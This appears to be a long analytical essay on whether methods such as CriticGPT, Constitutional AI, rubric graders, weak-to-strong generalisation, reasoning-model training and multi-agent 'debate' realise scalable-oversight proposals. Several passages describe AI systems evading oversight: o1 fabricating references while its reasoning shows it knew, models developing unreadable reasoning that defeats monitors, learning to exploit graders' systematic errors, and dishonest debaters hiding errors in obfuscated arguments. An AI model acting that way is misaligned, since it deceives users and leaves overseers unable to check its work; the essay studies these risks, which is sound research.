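Some contractors also worked with the critic. They received CriticGPT's comments as a draft and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors preferred the result to an unaided person's review 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with help outperform those without it 60% of the time. That is a fair summary as long as readers don't take it to mean that people caught 60% more bugs.

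Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer hallucinated bugs than the model did. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that they were mainly useful for filtering its output.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique marked down only 6% to a similar extent. The comparison is a little unfair to the unaided raters, because the critic hadn't already picked out their answers as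 suspicious. Still, the critic seems to be a good guide to which training examples a company should check again.

The experiment closest to the harder problem of 2018 gave a negative result. Researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code, and a critic's advice didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic used too little computation, since it wrote a single critique while the solutions came from many attempts. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, so a better one might succeed. But the positive results all come from easier cases, where a person could usually recognise a bug once somebody pointed it out.

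### Whether CriticGPT is recursive reward modelling

CriticGPT was trained on human judgements and helps people judge. In the 2018 notation, it could serve as A₁, the first agent in the chain. People would then use it while training A₂, for instance a better coding model, and A₂ would help them evaluate something even harder.

McAleese and colleagues did not take that step. They say the ideal experiment would train one coding model on feedback from people using a critic and another on feedback from people without one, then compare the code the two models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They note that this assumption could be wrong because the critic may have consistent biases, which the people using it would pass on to the model they train.

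An earlier version of CriticGPT influenced the training of later ones, because contractors looked for bugs that it missed. This was not recursion, because the earlier critic did not help anyone rank the later critic's work.

The paper calls the critique approach "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and leaves open whether further steps would work. It also warns that the code in the experiments was short, that real bugs may be spread over many lines, and that critics still report too many nonexistent bugs. OpenAI's announcement adds that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to correctly evaluate the answer to an extremely complex task. The 30,000-line payment change, with its flaw split between two distant files, has most of these difficulties.

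In its June 2024 announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate" similar models into its process for collecting human feedback, and that it planned to put the work into practice. People sometimes cite CriticGPT as a method that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, but these statements describe plans. A claim that a particular ChatGPT model learned from critic-assisted feedback needs evidence from a later description of that model's training.

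### When people defer to the assistant

A person may nominally make the final decision and still leave the judging to the AI. An experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule this out. They used a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only score the result at the end. If a method works here, it might also work when no experts exist.

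Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts. Participants talked to a chatbot they knew was unreliable before answering. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams, and the other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than people alone. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well without help.

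Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the chatbot otherwise. This can produce a higher score than either the person or the chatbot would get alone. But it doesn't protect against the chatbot's mistakes on questions the person knows nothing about, and as models improve, there are fewer questions on which the person knows better.

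Recchia and colleagues then ran their own study with 192 participants, using hard questions with two possible answers. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right (its accuracy was 75%). Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

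An interface that lets a person overrule the AI is therefore weak evidence that the person is supervising it. Better evidence would be that people reject the AI's advice much more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, is designed to replace people in part of the grading. The original method begins with a model answering a harmful request, criticising its answer against a written principle, and rewriting it. The model is then trained to give the rewritten answer straight away.

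The reinforcement learning stage is called RLAIF. The model writes two answers to a request, and an AI grader picks the one that better follows a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. A reward model is trained on many of these choices and then used as in RLHF. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, but for harmlessness the model made the comparisons, using principles that people wrote.

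Constitutional AI fits the definition of scalable oversight that OpenAI gave in 2023, because an AI system evaluates another's output, but not the one that McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI gave a year later. They describe scalable oversight as trying to make a human judge more accurate, and Constitutional AI doesn't make the judge more accurate. They list it with work on self-correction, where a model criticises and improves its own answers.

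The method helps with the problem from 2016 because it lets a small amount of human effort cover many more examples. It helps less with answers that are too difficult for people to judge. Most people can tell that a reply to an angry customer is insulting, and an AI grader simply does this faster. But a principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" gives the grader no new way to find out whether a long proof or a new drug design is sound.

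Current descriptions of Claude's training are brief. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution. The card also states that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models by, among other things, choosing between answers. So people still do some of the judging, but the card doesn't specify how much. The word "constitution" doesn't show that the company uses the 2022 procedure, or that AI graders have replaced people.

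### Rubrics and model graders

Researchers also use AI graders to extend reinforcement learning to fuzzy tasks. *Scale at ICLR 2026*, Scale AI's programme for a machine learning conference, includes a paper called "Rubrics as Rewards: Reinforcement Learning Beyond Verifiable Domains". In the simplest version of this method, an expert writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A model then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward.

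Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. A doctor might give 5 points for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention, 3 points for explaining how to check for dehydration, and −4 for suggesting aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that gives the urgent advice but suggests aspirin would get 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, for a reward of 0.125. An answer that gives both pieces of good advice and doesn't suggest aspirin would get all 8 points, for a reward of 1.

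Here the doctor sets the criteria before the model writes anything, and the AI grader then applies them to each answer in the doctor's place. Like recursive reward modelling, grading by rubric splits one hard evaluation into several easier ones, so both need the parts to cover everything important. A rubric for code might give marks for passing tests, clear comments and having no passwords in the files. The payment change could get full marks on all three and still contain the refund flaw.

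Other model graders work from a general instruction or, as in deliberative alignment, a written policy. They can adapt to unexpected answers, but their verdicts depend more on the grader's own judgement. OpenAI recognised in 2022 that AI assistance with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistant. This risk is greater when nobody reviews the individual verdicts.

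Recursive reward modelling keeps people judging at every step. A company might instead use this year's model to grade the next one, and that model to grade the one after. Without human supervision, this chain of AI graders is not recursive reward modelling, and a blind spot in the first grader can pass to all the others without anyone having a chance to notice.

A company could also use rubrics to help a person judge, which would be closer to the original proposal. For example, a model might study a long program and suggest what the rubric should cover, and an engineer might then check the suggestions, apply the rubric with the model's help and decide on a mark. A company that says it uses "rubric-based reward" therefore may or may not be practising scalable oversight.

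### Weak-to-strong generalisation

All the methods so far aim to produce good grades, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation aims to train a model that does better than its grader despite mistakes in the grades. OpenAI researchers introduced the experiment in 2023. They had a small model label some data, trained a larger model on those labels, and measured whether the larger model became more accurate than the small one. The small model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

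This can work because the larger model may have already learned much of what it needs in its initial training, so the labels only have to show which task to do. If the small model's mistakes are scattered, the larger model may learn the general pattern instead of the mistakes.

Researchers usually report the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (achieved − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

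The weak baseline is the small model's accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. "Achieved" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did only as well as the small model, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The PGR is negative if the large model did worse than the small one.

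A PGR does not measure the size of the gap. With a baseline of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a model that achieves 89% also scores 0.5, although it gained only one point. It is best to report the three accuracies along with the ratio.

More importantly, nobody can calculate a PGR without knowing the correct answers. Researchers need them to train the model that sets the ceiling and to mark all three models. On a task that people really can't judge, researchers couldn't measure any of the three scores. The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises the same difficulty for scalable oversight in general. It also asks what a supervisor should do if a system trained this way appears to misbehave, since the supervisor may have misunderstood.

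A high PGR on a task with known answers is still useful evidence if supervision fails there in the same way as in the real case. This is far from certain. A small model's errors may be fairly random, but people make systematic errors, such as trusting an answer because it is long or sounds confident. A capable model could learn to predict and repeat these errors because doing so would earn it higher marks.

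Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalisation counts as scalable oversight. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed "generalization" separately from scalable oversight, as a way to understand how models extend human oversight to tasks that people can't supervise. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* and Anthropic both include weak-to-strong generalisation among scalable oversight methods.

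### The automated researchers

The Superalignment team's stated goal was to build an automated alignment researcher. The team has since collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, and its former co-lead Jan Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In the April 2026 study, Anthropic had nine Claude agents work in parallel to improve weak-to-strong training. The study's subtitle describes this as using language models "to scale scalable oversight".

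After the agents had worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. On new sets of problems, it scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding, and the coding score was about twice that of the best method human researchers had tuned. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products, it found no statistically significant improvement.

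The agents could try one idea after another because each attempt received a score. Anthropic explains that a score of 1.0 means matching a model trained on "ground-truth labels", so the scoring relied on an answer key. The study is good evidence that AI agents can do research quickly when a program can mark the results. It is much weaker evidence about supervising work that nobody can mark, which is the problem the phrase "scalable oversight" suggests.

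Chen and colleagues are explicit about this limit. They chose ten alignment failures with public benchmarks that could be used to check whether a fix worked. Their automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that it closed, a measure similar to PGR. They did not present the result as progress on scalable oversight.

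### Which claims each method supports

The table shows how the five claims apply to the methods in this section. The mechanism column shows whether each method has the distinctive feature of recursive reward modelling.

| Method | Problem | Resemblance | Descent | Mechanism | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Yes | Strong | Yes, from recursive reward modelling | First step only | Better code reviews, but no test of a model trained on them |
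| Constitutional AI | Partly: it saves human effort | Some | Mainly from RLHF | No, the AI grader judges alone | Applies to harms that people can recognise |
| Rubric and model graders | Depends on the task | Some | Varies | Not unless they help a person to judge | Depends on the rubric and the grader |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes, including the harder version | Slight | A separate line of research | No, it leaves the judging as it is | Mixed results, on tasks with known answers |

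CriticGPT's label is the best justified. There is unusually good evidence that CriticGPT grew out of the 2018 proposal, since Leike was the proposal's lead author and co-authored the CriticGPT paper, which cites it. OpenAI had also named recursive reward modelling as its main direction two years before that paper. Maja Trębacz, one of the paper's lead authors, presented OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in 2025, so the reviewer plausibly descends from the 2018 proposal too.

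To support the full mechanism claim, OpenAI would have to train a coding model on critic-assisted judgements and then have people use that model to evaluate harder work, such as changes spread across many files. Planted bugs would again help show whether people were judging more accurately at each step or only agreeing more often with the assistant.

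## Amplification as a name for training reasoning models

Companies train reasoning models largely with verifiable rewards. In a simple version, a model attempts each problem many times, training makes the successful attempts more likely, and the improved model moves on to harder problems. Some writers and at least one company have called a loop like this iterated amplification.

It is understandable that people call the training of reasoning models amplification. A model that thinks for longer, or tries sixteen times instead of once, gets better results but uses more compute. Training on those results gives the model some of the benefit without the extra compute, so the next round starts from a stronger model. The 2018 proposal by Christiano and colleagues uses the same loop, except that the better results come from a person working with several copies of the model. If the label is right,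 some of the most capable models that companies sell are built on an alignment proposal, and people could reasonably count the models' success in its favour.

### Who has made the comparison

The comparison is older than reasoning models. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called DeepMind's new Go program a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. In 2022, after researchers had trained a language model on the conclusions of its own reasoning, a commenter on an online forum noticed the similarity to amplification. The commenter argued that if the model roughly simulates a person, this training is like asking simulated people to think about a problem and training a new model on their conclusions.

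OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made the idea popular. In January 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the pseudonymous writer gwern, who thought much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". In gwern's account, if an o1 session eventually reaches the right answer, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train o3 on what remains. The passage describes this loop without calling it amplification.

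A month later, Ord used the name explicitly in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), writing that AI companies might achieve a form of recursive self-improvement through "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA. Distillation here means training a model to reproduce the results of a system that uses more computation. A longer version that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gave the steps: use more computation to improve a model's performance, train a new model to match that performance without the extra computation, and repeat many times.

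Ord writes that this might work for language models, but warns that it could level off quickly, need a larger model at every step, or succeed only in areas such as mathematics and coding. He mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. But he writes that nobody had yet seen a company use the full method successfully on language models, and that this "should give pause".

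In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, a company called OpenBrain uses IDA to build a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to an explanatory box, early versions of IDA have worked for years on tasks with clear answers. The box also mentions earlier "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence, with a link to the 2018 amplification paper, which tested only five toy tasks.

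Neither Ord nor *AI 2027* counts the loop as a success for alignment. Ord worries that it could shorten the time to very powerful AI and leave the public knowing less about the best models. In *AI 2027*, the loop speeds up AI research while the company's safety team struggles to tell whether its model is honest. Christiano had proposed amplification as a way to keep capable systems aligned, but by 2025 people were using the name for a way to make systems more capable.

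### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using any human games. Its network takes a board position and predicts which moves a skilled player would choose and who will win. At first these predictions are random. Before each move, a search uses them to explore possible continuations in 1,600 steps and finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. After every 25,000 games, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the player who won. The new network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy in the next round.

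According to Ord, the program took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was beating that version by 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Its rating was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the world's best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network had learned enough from searching to play at a professional level without looking ahead.

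The general method is called expert iteration because the search acts as an expert for the network to imitate. Ord says the machine learning researcher Thomas Anthony and colleagues discovered it independently, as did Christiano, who was thinking about AI safety. All three versions date from 2017. Expert iteration is therefore only loosely a common ancestor of amplification and reasoning-model training, and amplification certainly isn't the ancestor of either expert iteration or reasoning-model training. An engineer who trains a model on the results of its own search could easily have taken the idea from work on Go.

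Christiano and colleagues say that the key difference between amplification and expert iteration is amplification's "lack of an external objective", such as winning a game. Training with verifiable rewards has an external objective, because the answer key determines whether an answer is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who wins. So on the difference they considered most important, training a reasoning model on mathematics is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification.

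*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* had already explained why this matters for safety. Christiano wrote that using AlphaGo's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, because the goal would leave out things people care about. But if a model starts out with goals close enough to the right ones, letting it "think longer" could make it both smarter and better aligned.

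That passage is probably the best support for calling reasoning models a form of amplification, since these models do think longer. However, Christiano was imagining a model whose own judgement improves as it thinks. Verifiable-reward training reinforces thoughts that lead to answers matching the answer key, whether or not those thoughts reflect good judgement.

An external objective also has advantages. A commenter on the 2017 post pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which stops the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Someone agreed in a reply that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable than amplification in general. This partly motivated the toy experiments of 2018.

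### The two loops side by side

The table compares the original form of amplification with AlphaGo Zero and with the simple kind of verifiable-reward training described above.

| | Iterated amplification | AlphaGo Zero | Verifiable-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks up the problem | A person, or a model that has learned to imitate the person | A search procedure | The model itself, in whatever way it likes |
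| Where the extra computation goes | Several copies of the model, answering subquestions | Looking ahead before each move | Longer working and more attempts |
| What the model learns from | The team's answer | The move the search chose, and the winner | A pass or fail for each of its own attempts |
| What makes a result good | How the person splits the question and combines the answers | The rules of Go | The answer key or the tests |
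| Where human judgement enters | In every example of splitting and combining | In the choice of game | In choosing the problems and writing the keys and tests |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Reasoning models often train without a person in the loop, but amplification also uses a model to imitate the person for most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated enough model could also take over choosing useful subquestions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that the amplified system doesn't always need an actual human. But the model standing in for the person does need to have learned from human decisions about how to split questions and weigh the answers.

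Reinforcement learning doesn't rule out amplification either. The 2018 experiments trained the model to imitate the team's answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications the model would instead be trained to maximise a reward based on the team's judgements. The objection that amplification is imitation, while o1 used reinforcement learning, therefore applies to the experiments. Whether it also applies to the proposal depends on where the reward comes from.

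Amplification was also meant for a different kind of task than mathematics with an answer key. Christiano and colleagues aimed it at tasks beyond human scale, and considered a training signal trivial to produce when a program can do the scoring.

Even the comparison with AlphaGo Zero has limits. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, the host Dwarkesh Patel explains that AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, so the network always has something to copy. With the simplest reinforcement learning for language models, the model may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before getting any feedback, and that feedback is only whether the answer was right. The training method then has to identify which tokens contributed to the result. Amplification is more like AlphaGo in this respect, since the team gives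 the model a better answer to copy.

The trained models also differ. Amplification and AlphaGo Zero both produce a model that has learned to imitate the slow process and can work without it, while a reasoning model usually still needs to reason at length.

### What the checker contributes

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of its attempts. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With a perfect checker, such as a reliable answer key, developers can train the model on only the successes. The model then gets good examples for nearly every problem without anyone showing it how to solve them.

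A grader used in place of the answer key might pass every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 attempts are right, the grader accepts those 200 and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 200 of the 280 accepted answers, or about 71%, are right.

The answers that the same grader accepts are far less reliable on harder problems. If the model succeeds on only 2% of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts 20 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. To get back to 71%, the grader could accept only about 0.8% of wrong answers. A grader that works well on today's problems can therefore become too unreliable to use as problems get harder, even if its error rate stays the same.

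Whether repeating the loop helps depends on why the grader makes mistakes. Assume, for simplicity, that after each round the model produces right and wrong answers in the same proportions as among the answers the grader accepted. If the grader's mistakes are random, a second round on the easier problems removes nine-tenths of the remaining wrong answers, and the share of right answers rises from 71% to 96%.

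But suppose the grader always accepts the same sort of wrong answer, such as one that is confident and neatly laid out. After the first round, all the model's wrong answers are of that sort. The grader now accepts everything, so the share of right answers stays at 71%, or 17% on the harder problems, however many times the loop repeats.

Some methods need neither an answer key nor a grader. If the 16 attempts give many different wrong answers but several agree on one number, a company could train the model on that number. Nothing outside the model decides what is right, so this is closer to amplification than ordinary verifiable-reward training is. The method doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. It is also hard to apply to fuzzy tasks. Sixteen pieces of advice about whether a town should move its hospital will all be different, and the most common recommendation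 may just be the most conventional one.

Amplification was supposed to work on questions like the one about the hospital. The person chooses the subquestions and decides how much each answer matters, and those choices give the training a source of standards, though an imperfect one. A loop that only makes the model think longer and keeps the answers a grader rates highly uses the grader's standards instead, and where the grader got them remains unexplained.

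*AI 2027* assumes that this gap closes. According to the box, ways of boosting a model's performance often rely on a "ground truth signal of accuracy", which is why the early versions worked on mathematics and code. By 2027 in the story, models can check more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the loop to work on many more tasks. If that happened in reality, it would solve much of the problem that amplification was meant to address, but the solution would come mostly from whatever made the checking reliable.

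### Deep Cogito's "alignment strategy"

The San Francisco company Deep Cogito says in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that it trained its language models with IDA, which it calls "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". The overseer is whoever or whatever supervises the training, such as the people who prepare the data or a larger model whose answers a smaller one copies.

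Deep Cogito's method has two steps. The model first uses more computation to reach a better solution, and the company then trains it to internalise the improvement. A footnote lists chain-of-thought reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses as techniques similar to the first step. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) explains that the aim is for the model to guess the result of its own reasoning without doing that reasoning. The company also gives its largest model feedback on the thinking process, not just the final output, and reports reasoning 60% shorter than a comparable DeepSeek model's.

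In one way, this is closer to the 2018 proposal than ordinary reasoning-model training is, because the model learns to directly give answers that it used to take longer to reach. But neither announcement mentions a person who splits questions or combines answers, or a model trained to imitate such a person. Deep Cogito says it uses the method in all areas, including those where no program can check the answer, but it doesn't explain what makes one answer better than another there.

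Apart from the label, the company describes a model that spends more computation to get better answers and then learns to give them quickly. This might make the model more capable, and the company's evidence is also about capability. In the April announcement, it compares the models with rivals on standard benchmarks, including tests of software tool use. It reports no results on whether the models are more honest, or whether they follow people's intentions better on tasks that people can't check. The company has therefore given a reason to believe that the training method works, but not that it is an "alignment strategy".

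VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* repeated the company's description of IDA as a novel alternative to RLHF. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, scientific paper or datasheet describing the training data for a later model, Cogito v2.1. Outsiders can download the model but can't check how closely its training followed any version of amplification.

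### Demski's argument against rewarding results

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that training against an outside score, which may be the main difference between verifiable-reward training and amplification, makes models less safe. *o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024) starts with an older model, GPT-4, writing out its reasoning because a user asked it to. Demski thinks this text shows, in a weak sense, how the model reached its answer, because GPT-4 learned language mostly by predicting human text and nobody trained it to write whatever private prompts would help it most.

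Training a model like o1 rewards any pattern of writing that leads to better answers. Clearer reasoning is one such pattern, but another might be an odd phrase that pushes the model towards the right answer for reasons unrelated to the phrase's meaning. In principle, the model could develop its own internal language, and people reading its reasoning would lose one of their few ways of seeing what it is doing.

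Demski also objects that reinforcement learning brings back an old problem. The harder a company optimises a model for a score, the more it matters that the score captures exactly what people want. GPT-4 had encouraged him because it seemed to have learned ordinary human concepts well enough not to suggest eliminating all life when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer. He believes these concepts are useful but could break under strong optimisation.

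This is a good reason to take the difference between the two loops seriously, because the safety argument for amplification also depended on learning from human decisions instead of from a score. It is a weaker reason to prefer amplification's end product, which doesn't keep the person's decomposition, while a reasoning model leaves at least some writing to inspect.

Several replies to the post make a similar point. One commenter thought that models trained to reason aloud might be safer than the alternatives if their reasoning stays faithful, meaning it reflects how the model actually reaches its answers. The commenter believed the reasoning could stay faithful but wouldn't necessarily do so by default.

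A defender of reasoning models compared a large model that does a calculation internally with a small one that can do it only by writing out the steps. If changing the small model's steps also changes its answer, the answer probably depends on those steps, and people can read them in a way they can't read the large model's internal calculation.

Another reply ranked four designs from safest to least safe: a model with little reinforcement learning, plus ordinary software that organises its work; reasoning models with safeguards to keep their written reasoning faithful; reasoning models without those safeguards; and models that think in streams of numbers instead of words. The commenter expected the capability ranking to be exactly the reverse and predicted that companies would move steadily down the list. On this view, readable reasoning lets researchers notice when their alignment methods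 have failed and try again, though it doesn't make a model aligned.

Much of the discussion was about possible safeguards. A company could grade each step of the reasoning as well as the answer, but a grader that rewards understandable text can miss hidden patterns in text that looks normal. A company could also have another model paraphrase the reasoning, and reward the first model only if the paraphrase is still useful. This should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording, as long as the paraphraser rewrites thoroughly enough and the first model can't learn to manipulate the paraphraser.

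The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) provides some evidence that the reasoning is useful to read. Researchers had GPT-4o check about 100,000 responses from an early version of o1, and the reasoning behind them, for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them. In 43 cases, the model had made something up and its reasoning suggested that it knew, often because a user had asked for references it couldn't look up. Someone who read only the answers might have taken these references for honest mistakes.

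The check can only catch deception that appears in the written reasoning. OpenAI calls it an open research question whether that reasoning accurately reflects the model's thinking. This is the point on which Demski and his critics disagree. The evidence from o1 shows that rewarding results had not made the written reasoning useless by late 2024. It doesn't show that the reasoning will stay informative as companies train models harder, and Demski's argument was mostly about the eventual effects of this kind of training.

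### Which claims hold, and what companies have not disclosed

Reasoning models resemble amplification. Both use extra computation to get better results and then train on those results, and Christiano suggested longer thinking as a possible amplification step. There is much less support for the claim that reasoning models descend from amplification, since three groups found this loop independently and the people who describe it today often point to AlphaGo. Deep Cogito says that it uses IDA, which is reasonable evidence about its own models. OpenAI employed Christiano when he published the 2018 proposal, so its engineers may well have known about the idea, but that doesn't show that they built o1 from it.

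The problem and mechanism claims both fail for training on mathematics and code with known answers. A program can check the work, and this check replaces the human decisions that define a good answer in amplification. The safety claim fails too, because amplification was never proposed as a way to raise scores on checkable problems. The success of this training still supports one assumption behind amplification, that a model can learn from a slower and more capable version of itself.

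Fuzzy tasks are harder to assess because companies have published so little. The o1 system card's section on data and training says that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and that the model learned to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. It doesn't say what earned a reward, so readers of Demski's post had to guess whether OpenAI graded each step, the final answer or something else. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, suggested a simple explanation. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* described R1's approach as "guess & check", with no elaborate search and no separate model to grade the steps. Whether o1 was trained the same way can only be inferred from this.

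A company could be using something much closer to amplification on tasks without an answer key. For example, it might have experts break up difficult questions with a model's help, train another model to imitate how they do it, and use the combined system's judgements as the reward. From the outside, the resulting model could look just like one trained by guess and check.

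## Debate as a name for models that argue or answer together

People now use "debate" for three things. In the 2018 proposal, it is a training game in which two copies of a model compete before a weaker judge. Since 2023, it has also meant a way of answering questions in which several models read each other's answers and revise their own. More recently, reviewers have applied it to commercial products that run several agents on one request and merge the results.

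Models appear to argue in all three, so the three are easy to confuse. The alignment proposal's argument for safety depends on what each model is rewarded for and who judges the exchange, and readers can't determine either from a transcript. Someone who hears that a chatbot's agents debate before answering could conclude, without enough evidence, that millions of people already use the proposal.

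### Models that compare answers

Yilun Du and colleagues described an early version of the answering method in 2023 as a way to improve language models' reasoning and factual accuracy. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. The group then settles on a common answer, for example by majority vote.

Voting helps even without discussion, provided the models make different mistakes. If three models each get 70% of questions right and their errors are independent, the majority answer will be right about 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority answer will be right only 70% of the time. Discussion can improve on voting when one model points out another's mistake, but it can also lead the other models to adopt a mistake that one of them states confidently.

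*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) classes "LLM debate" as "collaborative peer agents" and gives convergence on an incorrect view as one of its risks. But in the 2018 game, the debaters are opponents. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore separates debate before a judge from methods that rely on discussion and voting.

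### What xAI and OpenAI call their products

When xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, it used the term "parallel test-time compute" rather than "debate". The term means extra computation that runs side by side while the model answers. xAI credited the model to progress on this technique and said that it let Grok consider several hypotheses at once. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* quotes Musk comparing the agents to a study group. He said that they work independently and then compare their work, and that often only one has found the trick, which it shares with the others. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) also described the agents as collaborating.

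The word "debate" is prominent in coverage of a later model, Grok 4.20. It appears in the headline of Intelligibberish's *Grok 4.20 Turns AI Into a Debate Team* (2026), and LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* reports that four agents "debate among themselves". xAI uses milder words in its technical documentation, where several agents "discuss and collaborate" on a request and a leader agent combines their findings into the final answer.

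The word "debate" may have come from xAI rather than from commentators. Skila AI attributes the phrase "think, debate, consensus, synthesize" to xAI, but this evidence is second-hand. If xAI did use the phrase, it put "consensus" directly after "debate", which fits models working toward a shared answer better than models competing to win.

OpenAI describes its multi-agent feature, available in beta with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, as delegation. A root agent divides a task into independent parts, gives them to subagents that work in parallel, and combines the results. Of the 2018 proposals, this is closest to the team in iterated amplification, but without the person in charge or the training step.

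### What answer-merging leaves out

The safety argument for debate depends on debaters with opposed incentives and a judge weaker than they are. Merging answers meets neither condition, because the agents share the task of producing a good answer and the leader that combines their work is a member of the same team.

Four agents reviewing the 30,000-line payment change in parallel are more likely than one to find the refund flaw, because each may look in different places. But if training has made the model approve code too readily, because users liked quick approvals, all four agents would have that habit, including the leader. None would gain anything by objecting. In a debate, the opponent of the change can win only by finding something wrong with it, so an opponent that approved the change too readily would lose.

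According to Intelligibberish, Grok 4.20 has an agent called Lucas that acts as a sceptic and pushes back when the other three agents agree too quickly. This makes the system look more like debate, and it may well catch errors. Intelligibberish also reports xAI's claim that the design cut hallucinations from about 12% to 4.2%. That would be a large gain in accuracy, but it isn't evidence that a weaker judge can get true answers from a model that has an incentive to hide them.

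### Obfuscated arguments

Researchers began testing whether debate can do this well before any of these products existed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people played every part and argued about physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To block it, the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had no access to the rest of the debate.

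A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. This is called an obfuscated argument, and the researchers had no fix for it.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and claims separately that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one was false could factor the number, which is far too hard.

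The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the test works. Whichever argument the judge examines, almost every step is correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

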